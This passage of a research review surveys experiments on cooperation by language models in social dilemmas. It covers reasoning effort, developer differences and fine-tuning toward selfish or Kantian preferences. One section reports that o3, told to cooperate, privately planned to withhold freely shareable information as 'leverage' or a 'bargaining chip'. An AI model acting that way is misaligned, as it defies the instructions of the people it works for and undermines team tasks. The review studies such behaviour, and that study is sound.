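| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0 | 36.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 100.0 | 54.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 100.0 | 37.2 |

When the models could not see past rounds, reasoning lowered cooperation in all seven, from an average of 97 percent to 43 percent. But every model cooperated at least 99 percent of the time, with or without reasoning, once it could see just one past round. The theory of repeated games predicts roughly this, because each round is in effect a one-shot game if nobody can see the past.

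The prompt also told the models to maximise their own total long-run payoff. Defecting when no history was visible served that goal, and the models that answered without reasoning failed to pursue it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reasoning helps models act on a stated goal than that it makes them selfish.

Results in the other three games were more mixed. Across all four games, with 80 past rounds visible, cooperation was lower with reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, higher in four and the same in seven, though some of the differences were tiny. Liu and colleagues emphasise cases such as Llama 3.3 in a trust game, where cooperation fell from 100 to 7 percent. In the public goods game, however, Gemma never cooperated without reasoning and cooperated 53 percent of the time with it. Each setting was repeated only three times, and the runs could differ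 completely. In one setting, Llama 4 Scout's average of 67 percent seems to come from two runs of full cooperation and one of none.

Among models that reasoned, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations as more of the history became visible. For GPT-OSS 20B in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 92 percent with two rounds visible to 21 percent with 80. To find out why, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the cause was what the record contained, not its length. Liu and colleagues suggest that models reasoning over a long record list old defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

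What a model reasons about may also affect how much it cooperates. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in that game rose from 50 percent to almost 100, and it also rose sharply in the three games it was not trained on. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98 percent of them ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead.

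### Reasoning settings in newer models

Many newer models let users turn reasoning on and off or adjust its amount, so researchers can test its effect without comparing two separately trained models. The effects on cooperation have mostly been small. Affonso found average cooperation rates of 28.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26.5 percent for its thinking version across several cooperation games, most of them ten rounds long. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point. DeepSeek R1, which never cooperated in Li and Shirado's one-shot dilemmas, cooperated at a steady, moderate rate in Affonso's repeated games.

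These comparisons probably understate the effect of reasoning. Affonso's standard models also wrote visible text while deciding, so the comparison was between more reasoning and less. Switching off a model's thinking setting doesn't always stop it from reasoning either. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3 8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens (short pieces of text) on competition mathematics problems with thinking on, and 4,062 with it off.

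*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested Gemini at four levels of reasoning effort in a prisoner's dilemma in which the model learned how similar its partner was. Cooperation was broadly the same at every level. The one clear difference was that the switch between defection and cooperation was gradual at low effort and very sharp at high effort.

Reasoning can lead a model to cooperate here if it treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the model with probability *s*. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperation is worth 2*s* on average and defection is worth *s* + 3(1 − *s*), or 3 − 2*s*, so cooperation is worth more if *s* is above 3/4. Many decision theorists reject this argument, because the model's choice doesn't cause its partner's and defection still has the higher payoff whatever the partner does. For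 a model that uses the argument, more reasoning should make the threshold sharper, as it did for Gemini.

Reasoning can also lead models to misjudge what their partners will do. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) studied a task in which two agents share a goal but have not agreed on how to signal to each other. The smaller models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, scored worse at higher reasoning effort because they were more likely to invent a convention and assume that their partner would follow it. On another measure, Claude Opus 5 improved from 0 to 74 percent with more effort. The same error could affect cooperation wherever a model's choice depends on what it expects from others, although this task is not a social dilemma, since neither agent gains by defecting.

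### Reciting the textbook

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about game theory. A model that reasons about a public goods game may reproduce the standard answer, which is to free-ride, much as an economics student might. Its written steps would then look like a calculation, but the answer would come from its training text. That text could also lead it to cooperate, because it includes experiments in which people often contributed about half of their money.

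The simplest precaution against recitation is to disguise the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two choices blue and yellow and never mentions prisoners or the game's name to the model. The study of the cooperative-override circuit includes games described only as a "Two-Player Decision Task", with choices named Circle and Square. Li and Shirado used "Option A" and "Option B". But a model can recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs alone, so new labels don't rule out recitation.

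A stronger test would change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. If contributions in Li and Shirado's public goods game were multiplied by five instead of two, a player who contributed 100 points would get 125 back, so a model that calculates should contribute. Li and Shirado didn't try this, but they found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when players started with more points. The dominant strategy is the same at any endowment, so o1 was not simply reciting it.

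*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports this kind of test on twelve small open models. In one version of a ten-round dilemma, cooperation was the dominant strategy in every round. Qwen3 32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds. Defecting in the final round is the standard advice for the ordinary game, but in this version it only lost the model points. Three of the ten models with usable results showed this pattern.

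In an altered ultimatum game, a player who refused an offer received 40 points instead of nothing, so anyone maximising points should have refused every offer below 40. Qwen3 32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to where people usually start accepting in the ordinary game. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, including one of 10 points. The only model that switched from refusing to accepting at 40 was a small version of DeepSeek R1, which was also the only model in the group trained to reason.

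That result suggests that reasoning can make a model less dependent on remembered answers. The same model followed the payoffs closely but still cooperated in 73 percent of rounds in the ordinary repeated dilemma. However, this is only one model, and it completed only part of the tests. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the games, and their answers did not predict how they played. This is evidence against the idea that models defect because they can name the game, but a model might still follow a remembered pattern without being able to name its source.

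Small changes to a prompt can also have a large effect on cooperation. Telling Qwen3 8B to think step by step lowered its cooperation in the repeated dilemma by 99 percentage points. Listing the two choices in the opposite order, with the rules and payoffs unchanged, lowered Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 points. An experiment that tests reasoning with a single prompt can't show how much its result depends on that prompt's wording, so researchers need to repeat the comparison across many wordings of the same game.

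## Comparisons across language models and generations

Reasoning models usually also differ from ordinary ones in developer, training data and safety training, so a difference in how much they cooperate may not come from reasoning. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* compares two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama3-8B, in a game that pays nothing back until the group has invested enough. Qwen tended to free-ride and its groups stalled, while Llama's groups reached the profitable stage. The paper attributes this to Qwen's stronger reasoning, but with only one model on each side, any other difference between Alibaba's and Meta's training could explain the result equally well.

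### Reasoning models in a public goods game

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared more models. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, each with 20 tokens per round. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. With a multiplier of 1.6, each token contributed returned about 0.23 tokens to the giver if all seven agents were in one group. One token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and one token spent on punishment took three from the target. In the table, free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer.

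| | Tokens given, out of 20 | Chose group with sanctions | Free-riding | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
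| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

Every ordinary model gave more than every reasoning model (the bottom five rows). But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the widest gap, between Llama and o1-mini, could also reflect differences between Meta's and OpenAI's models. Compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-mini gave 8.3 fewer tokens and o3-mini at high effort only 1.1 fewer. The ordinary models also did some reasoning, because every prompt asked for a justification along with the choice, and the prompt for choosing a group told the agent to reason deeply about its strategy.

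The three o3-mini rows best isolate the effect of reasoning because they come from one model at different settings. Average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Yet free-riding was also most common at high effort. Both happened because moderate contributions nearly disappeared. Agents gave between 6 and 14 tokens 93 percent of the time at low effort but only 5 percent of the time at high effort, when they gave 15 or more 66 percent of the time.

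This pattern needs more testing, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of o3-mini at high effort and one of o1-preview. The seven agents in a run react to each other, so a single run is closer to one observation than to seven.

The high-effort group also earned less than the low-effort group, despite contributing more. Without sanctions, average earnings would be

40 + 0.6 × average contribution

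The 40 in the formula is the 20 tokens for contributing plus another 20 for the sanctioning stage. Rewards only move tokens between players, but each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. By this formula, o3-mini at high effort should have earned 47.5 tokens per round, but it earned 37.0. Each agent therefore lost more than 10 tokens per round to punishment, which left the group worse off than if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o-mini lost about 7.5 tokens in the same way, so large losses from punishment weren't limited to reasoning models.

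### What the models wrote about their choices

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to categorize the agents' stated reasons. When models with high and stable contributions explained how much they gave, 92 percent of their explanations appealed to cooperation, compared with 28 percent for models whose contributions declined, chiefly o1-mini. The models with declining contributions appealed to equilibrium or rational self-interest in 36 percent of their explanations and to free-riding in 28 percent, compared with 4 percent and almost zero for the cooperative models.

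But some form of economic reasoning appeared in both groups' explanations, in 86 percent of the cooperative models' and 92 percent of the others'. In one round, Llama's explanation for giving all 20 tokens was partly that this would increase its own payoff. That is wrong if only that round's pot counts, because Llama gets back less than a quarter of each token it gives. It could be right if other members reward large contributors, which the explanation also mentioned. Some of Llama's cooperation may therefore reflect an arithmetical error or an expectation of rewards rather than concern for the group.

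A model may also give a plausible reason for a choice it would have made anyway. The researchers grouped the models by how they played and then compared their reasons, so we'd expect the generous group to give more cooperative reasons even if those reasons had no effect on their choices.

Changes to the rules give some evidence that doesn't rely on explanations. When the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, the giver lost less on each contribution and the group gained more, but o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. Llama gave 94 percent of its tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2 or 2.5. Describing the game as a community project reduced o1-mini's free-riding from 69 to 46 percent, so its defection depended partly on the wording. Each variation was again run only once.

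### Twenty-five models from seven developers

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. In the ten games that measured cooperation, the models' average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Success rates in coordination games varied much less, from 62 to 85 percent.

Affonso's data count against the claim that reasoning in itself causes defection. The reasoning models scored higher on games of strategic depth in all three pairs that Affonso compared, which suggests they reasoned better about strategy. But cooperation hardly differed in two of the pairs, and in the third the reasoning model cooperated more, with a rate of 36.6 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 31.0 percent for DeepSeek V3.

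Cooperation rates also moved in opposite directions across generations. OpenAI's fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies added more reasoning to their models over this period. If reasoning alone lowered cooperation, Google's models should have become less cooperative too.

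The fall at OpenAI is less general than it appears from those two figures, which compare a Mini model with an even smaller one. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation still fell sharply, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 percent. There is no steady decline among the larger models, where GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 percent and GPT-5.4 48.4 percent. Google's rise doesn't extend to every recent model either, since Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7 percent.

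Differences in opponents account for part of the range, because most models respond to what their partner did. The nine most capable models played only against fixed strategies, such as copying the other player's last move, and had one trial per combination of game and opponent. The other 16 also played against each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after a partner had cooperated and 5 percent after a defection, compared with 69 and 5 percent for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. But Opus's partners had cooperated in 72 percent of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in only 50 percent. If both models had met partners who cooperated half the time, Opus would have cooperated in about 49 percent of rounds and Haiku in 37 percent, a gap of 12 points instead of the observed 32.

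This adjustment probably overcorrects, because a cooperative model leads partners who copy it to cooperate more. It also makes little difference for the least cooperative models. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2 percent of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

Affonso concludes that the developer is the main predictor of cooperation. The developer accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in cooperation rates among the 25 models, but dividing the models at random into groups of the same sizes would account for 25 percent on average. Affonso's "thinking model" label accounts for about 1 percent, but only three models have it, and some of the others, such as Gemini 3 Flash, may also have reasoned before answering. Cooperation varies widely among models of similar strategic ability, but the data do not clearly show which part of a developer's training is responsible.

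Behavior in the final round of the ten-round games also reflects strategic reasoning, because players can no longer punish defection. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54 percent in the ninth round to zero in the tenth, whereas Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at about 57 percent. GPT-4.1's dropped from 47 percent to under 2 percent even though it is not a reasoning model, so a model evidently doesn't need special training in reasoning to defect when the game is about to end.

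A model's rank also depends heavily on the experiment, so cooperation rates from one set of games are a poor guide to how a model will behave in another. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in the earlier study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where it played with copies of itself that could reward it for giving. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 19.9 percent of the time, and did so more often after a partner's defection (22 percent) than after cooperation (14 percent).

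### Older and newer models with the same partners

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026) avoided the problem of different opponents by giving every model the same scripted partners. It compared three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three that can reason at length (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma presented as an investment game. The partner had a good, bad or unknown reputation and followed either a generous strategy or an extortionate one, which cooperated just enough to encourage the other player to keep cooperating. After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's facial expression.

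The newer models were not less cooperative overall. Claude 4.6 cooperated in 56.7 percent of rounds and Claude 3.5 in 56.8 percent, while GPT-5.2 cooperated in 54.4 percent and GPT-4o in 42.9 percent. But the three newer models were highly selective, cooperating on average in 91 percent of rounds with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones. Reputation had a smaller effect, with cooperation rates of 62 percent for partners with a good reputation and 42 percent for those with a bad one.

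The harmony game helps to show whether the newer models understood the payoffs, because cooperating earned more than defecting whatever the partner did. Cooperating earned a model 8 points if the partner cooperated and 7 if not, while defecting earned 7 or 3. All three newer models cooperated in every round, even with hostile partners who had bad reputations, while the older ones cooperated only about 60 percent of the time. More accurate reasoning raised cooperation here, as expected if reasoning helps a model see which choice earns more points.

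Even with thinking effort at its lowest setting, the newer models still cooperated in the harmony game, except for one defection by Claude 4.6. The researchers suggest that training may have given these models abilities that they can use with little deliberation. In a supplementary test, none of the six open models cooperated fully in the harmony game, including the two thinking models.

In the main runs, only the newer models had to explain every decision. Asking for written reasons can itself change a model's choices, so that request could also account for part of the difference between generations.

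In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player could earn 7 points instead of 5 by defecting against a cooperator. With generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected and Gemini 3 did some of each, depending mainly on the partner's reputation. When the partner had a good reputation and a friendly expression, GPT-5.2 rated the likelihood of cooperation at 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 but defected in all ten runs, so low expectations don't explain its choice. It was either pursuing its own points or applying a rule about last rounds. Frank and colleagues asked students about a similar case, in which the partner was certain to cooperate.

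### Withholding help that costs nothing

In a social dilemma, a model can justify defecting on the grounds that it brings a higher payoff. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested models in a setting that removed this justification. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could send a piece at no cost and keep a copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue. Perfect play would complete about 204 tasks.

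To find out why groups fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit finished tasks. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to send requests and submit finished tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the number completed under perfect play.

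| | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did very well when the system answered for them, so they knew how to ask for information and finish tasks. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models failed because they withheld information.

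The evidence of unwillingness to share is good for o3 but doubtful for o3-mini. In normal play, o3-mini answered 95 percent of requests and reached half of the maximum output, which fell to 17 percent only when an automatic system made the requests. Simple unwillingness to share would have lowered the response rate in normal play too. The automatic system asked every holder of a missing piece in every round, so the agents may have struggled with the number of messages.

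o3 answered only 60 percent of requests in normal play, and its private notes suggest why. About 39 percent of them contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. o3 also used market terms such as "trade" and "bargaining position" 27 times per 1,000 words, although the environment had no market. It described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". GPT-5-mini used such terms 14 times per 1,000 words, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 fewer than twice.

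As with the public goods game, these notes might be justifications rather than causes. But o3's output also nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to about 100, when agents earned a small bonus, worth a tenth of a task, for each piece they sent. o3 could evidently have shared much more without the bonus.

This behaviour doesn't fit the self-interest model very well. A selfish agent has no direct reason to send or withhold the information. It might gain by demanding something in return, and o3 described its plans this way, but the instructions had set a different goal. o3 seems to have treated a team task as a negotiation, much as a student who has learned to see a situation as a strategic game might ignore a rule about sharing.

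Reasoning models did both very well and very badly in this study. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to perfect play, while o3 came second from last. GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, did worst. Yadav and colleagues also report that general capability did not predict performance (correlation 0.16), but eight models are too few to establish that, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8.

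### The newest models

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B. Six players started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player paid 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund held less than 120 units at the end, there was a probability *p* that all players would lose whatever they had kept. Players did not get their contributions back in either case.

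If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If no one contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. Contributing therefore benefits the group only if *p* is above one half. At a risk of 10 percent, players who meet the target keep 20 units each, but would have kept 36 on average if no one had contributed.

In groups made up of copies of one model, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, even though this cost them money and helped nobody. A simple cooperation score would make this waste look generous. Several of the models correctly identified the strategy with the higher average payoff at a given risk, yet their contributions hardly changed.

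More neutral wording made little difference. When told that only their own cash payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from low contributions at low risk to an equal share at high risk. Huynh and colleagues call the models' usual behaviour a default. The experiment can't show how reasoning affects that default, because it used one model per developer, and the Grok and Qwen models were non-reasoning versions.

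These defaults may not last when different models play together. In mixed groups, one agent that stopped paying in the last round could make an otherwise successful group miss the target. Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents copying whichever model earned more. In a population of six, copying favoured the model that contributed least. In larger populations with random groups, it favoured a model that paid exactly its share, provided that the risk was moderate or high.

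### Games and deployed agents

None of these studies observed agents doing real work for users. Huynh and colleagues tested commercial models, as did Affonso, but both used games with imaginary payoffs. Deployed agents often have further training, tools and detailed instructions about whose interests to serve, any of which could change how they cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation in social dilemmas, leaves the study of agents with further training or supporting software to future research.

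Two other studies use tasks that look more like work. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents working together performed much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. That could happen without free-riding, because agents with a common goal can still fail to coordinate. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that how models play cooperation games predicts how well they perform in teams on scientific tasks, though the tasks used synthetic data in a controlled setting.

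## Language models trained on economics or on payoffs

Fine-tuning is the most direct test of whether training changes cooperation, because researchers can compare a model before and after training that they chose for it, which rules out self-selection. They also have a complete record of the training material, which they don't have for a student's degree.

Further training of any kind can change how a model plays. A study that attributes a change to economics therefore needs to include a second copy of the model, trained for just as long on a different subject, much as the classroom studies needed astronomy and nutrition classes for comparison.

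### A model that studied economics problems

Zhou and colleagues gave something close to an economics course to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek R1. They assembled 1,800 questions on economics and game theory, with more on the topics that models found hardest. The model first learned to imitate 868 worked solutions by a larger model, all of which reached the correct answer. It then practised on the 1,800 questions by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries several answers and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A fully correct answer scored 5 points and a wrong one lost 3. The score did not depend on how much anyone in the question earned.

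The trained model, called Recon, answered 186 of 300 new questions correctly, compared with 145 before training. To see whether training affected its behaviour, Zhou and colleagues had copies of the model play each other in ten games, 20 times each. The share of plays that ended in a Nash equilibrium rose from 59 to 69 percent. Two games, Wait-Go and Hot-Cold, account for about three quarters of that gain.

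In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection rose from 95 to 100 percent, a difference of one play in 20. Even if both copies cooperated in that play, only 2 of the 40 choices before training were cooperative, so training could have lowered cooperation by at most 5 percentage points. A second test, against GPT-4o-mini, also left little room for a decline, because the model won every prisoner's dilemma before and after training.

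The other games don't show whether the copies cooperated more. Nash play in the Stag Hunt rose from 50 to 60 percent, but that game has two equilibria, both players choosing "stag" and both choosing "hare", and the score counts them equally.

The syllabus would not necessarily discourage cooperation. It included 650 questions on repeated games, many of them about how the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation, and 250 on backward induction. In one example question, two firms can compete or collude, and collusion is more profitable for each firm whatever the other does. A model that mastered this material might defect more in one-shot games and cooperate more in repeated ones, but Zhou and colleagues do not report cooperation rates for repeated games.

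Recon also had no control model trained on another subject. Some of the gain in equilibrium play could come from extra practice at reasoning, which chemistry problems might also have provided. Recon shows that training on economics problems can make a small model play closer to equilibrium in some games, but it barely tests the effect on cooperation. A better test would start with a model that cooperates about half the time, so that its cooperation could either rise or fall.

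### Teaching GPT-4o two sets of preferences

GPT-4o's cooperation rate started much higher, so it could fall further. Lu and colleagues tested the model on a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before making their own. They ran the game 50 times with each of six sets of payoffs and compared the results with those of 112 people from an experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024). As first mover, GPT-4o cooperated 97 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for people. People's rate ranged from 18 to 43 percent depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o's hardly changed.

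The wording of the instructions could matter more than the money. When GPT-4o received the same instructions as the human participants, it cooperated 95 percent of the time even after its partner had defected. With reworded instructions, it cooperated 2 percent of the time in that situation.

Before training the model, Lu and colleagues tried using the prompt to describe the preferences they wanted. Telling GPT-4o to be self-interested lowered its cooperation as first mover to 66 percent. But it always cooperated after its partner had cooperated, when a selfish player should defect. It also cooperated more often after a defection than it had without the instruction.

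They then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to choose as *homo economicus* would and another to choose as *homo moralis* would. Each copy learned from 400 worked examples, all sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. In these examples, they assumed that 28 percent of partners would return cooperation and 11 percent would cooperate after a defection, which were people's average guesses in the earlier experiment.

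An example with payoffs of 90, 81, 38 and 34 shows what *homo economicus* learned. As second mover, it earns 90 by defecting against a cooperator and 81 by cooperating. Against a defector, it earns 38 by defecting and 34 by cooperating. It therefore defects either way. As first mover, it has to weigh the partner's likely reply:

cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

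So a purely selfish player should cooperate first here and defect when moving second.

### The utility function that asks "what if everyone did this?"

The examples for *homo moralis* used a different objective, which combines the player's expected payoff with the payoff from a world where the partner acts the same way:

utility = (1 − *k*) × payoff given beliefs about the partner + *k* × payoff if the partner acts as you do

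The weight *k* runs from 0, for a purely selfish player, towards 1, for one who considers only the universal rule. In the one-shot dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars, suppose that the partner will cooperate with probability *p*. The two choices are then worth:

cooperate: (1 − *k*) × 2*p* + *k* × 2

defect: (1 − *k*) × (1 + 2*p*) + *k* × 1

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2*k* − 1, which does not depend on *p*. Cooperation is therefore better than defection when *k* is above 1/2, and equally good when *k* is exactly 1/2. With *k* = 0.6, cooperation is worth 0.2 more than defection, however likely the partner is to cooperate. A course that made such a player more pessimistic about others would not change her choice, although it could change the choice of someone who dislikes inequality.

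Beliefs about the other player's choice drop out of the calculation because defecting gains exactly $1 either way, but they can matter with other payoffs. The universal rule doesn't always favour mutual cooperation. In one of the six test games, the payoffs were 90, 45, 15 and 10. Mutual cooperation gives each player 45. If one defects and the other cooperates, they get 90 and 10, an average of 50. Someone equally likely to be in either role would therefore do better if everybody defected when moving first and cooperated in reply. A version of the *homo moralis* model without cues about its identity did this in every run, so it seems to have learned more than a habit of cooperating.

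### What each version did after training

The table shows how often each player cooperated in the sequential dilemma, as a percentage averaged over the six sets of payoffs.

| | Moving first | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 31 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 98 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, told to be self-interested | 66 | 100 | 34 |
| GPT-4o, told to be moral | 99 | 99 | 0 |
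| Trained as *homo economicus* | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained as *homo moralis* | 98 | 89 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Training as *homo economicus* reduced cooperation by the second mover to 0 percent, even when the first mover had already cooperated. Lower expectations of the partner can't explain this, because the second mover knows what the partner did. Training as *homo moralis* left most of that cooperation in place, at 89 percent. Both kinds of training were equally formal and used the same kind of game, so the objective they taught accounts for the difference.

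The experiment is less informative about whether training can raise cooperation, because GPT-4o already cooperated almost every time as first mover and in reply to cooperation. The *homo moralis* training could hardly raise its cooperation further. A fairer test would give the same training to o3-mini or o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning models, which almost never cooperated in the dilemma.

Those two models defected without Lu and colleagues' training, so a model doesn't need to be trained in self-interest to behave selfishly in this game. Lu and colleagues note that OpenAI optimised both models for science, mathematics and coding. But the models also differ from GPT-4o in other ways, so the comparison can't show that technical training caused their defection. Their defection makes the missing control in the Recon study more important.

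As first mover, the *homo economicus* model cooperated every time in all six games, even though defecting would have earned more given its stated expectations of its partner. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training examples caused this. They had selected most of the examples to distinguish a selfish player from an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality, and in many of these the best strategy was to cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second. The model may have learned this strategy without learning to recalculate it for each game.

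Its behaviour in other games supports that suspicion. In a trust game, it returned money to the investor 55 percent of the time, although a selfish player would always keep it. That figure fell to 9 percent in the version without identity cues. In the ultimatum game, it refused every offer of 15 points, even though refusing left it with only 10. GPT-4o had accepted that offer about half the time before its training in self-interest, and o3-mini always accepted it. Training changed the model's choices in the dilemma much more reliably than it gave the model a general preference for its own payoff.

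### From the dilemma to prices

Lu and colleagues also had the models play two competing firms that set prices for 300 rounds. Here, cooperation means keeping prices high at the customers' expense. If each firm maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge 1.47. The price that maximises their joint profit is 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table shows the average price over the last 20 rounds when each model played a copy of itself.

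| | Prompt about long-run profit | Prompt about undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| *Homo economicus* | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| *Homo moralis* | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The *homo economicus* model cooperated less with its rival than GPT-4o did, so the effect of training on the dilemma may have carried over to a quite different task. But each cell had only three runs. Both kinds of training also lowered prices, so fine-tuning on any economic examples might have had that effect.

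The *homo moralis* model's prices don't fit the utility function used to generate its training examples. A firm that asks what it would earn if its rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more. If both firms maximised the universalising utility with *k* = 1/2 in a single round, each would charge about 1.71, well above the selfish price of 1.47. The trained model charged less than *homo economicus* under both prompts, and slightly less than 1.47 under one of them. Lu and colleagues consider the low prices consistent with Kantian preferences. That could be true if the universal rule covered customers' interests, but the utility in the training examples included only the player's own payoff.

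A question about self-driving cars gave a third pattern. People in an earlier study approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians, but were more willing to buy cars that protect the passengers. This is a social dilemma, since everyone is safer on the road if other people buy the sacrificing car. The *homo economicus* model rated its willingness to buy that car at 20 out of 100 for travelling with family and 87.5 for travelling with a coworker. It rated the protective car even lower, at 0 and about 1 respectively. So it did not free-ride as people did, perhaps because GPT-4o's earlier safety training still affected its answers.

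### Rewards for playing the game

Researchers can also train a model by letting it play a game and rewarding the results, instead of showing it examples of the right choice. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma 2, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters, this way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They based the reward on the model's own payoff, on the two players' combined payoff, or on a moral rule that penalized betraying a cooperative partner.

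In a dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars, cooperating always raises the combined payoff, so a model rewarded for that total should cooperate even with a partner who keeps defecting. A penalty for betraying cooperators removes the reason to exploit a cooperative partner if it exceeds the $1 gained by defecting, but it still allows the model to retaliate against a defector.

Training the model on its own payoff taught it a selfish strategy, and further training with moral rewards could make it unlearn that strategy. This is evidence that training can raise cooperation, which Lu and colleagues' experiment could not provide. It also shows that the selfish behaviour was reversible, at least in a small model that had learned it recently.

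Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other two-player games. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but not all equally well. A model that has learned to pick the cooperative option in one payoff table may do the same in another without weighing the consequences. *MoralReason* (2025) criticises both this study and the work by Lu and colleagues for testing models on situations close to the training games. The objection applies more to tests on other payoff tables than to Lu and colleagues' tests on pricing and self-driving cars, but the results of those more distant tests were also the hardest to explain.

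### Models that learn by playing themselves

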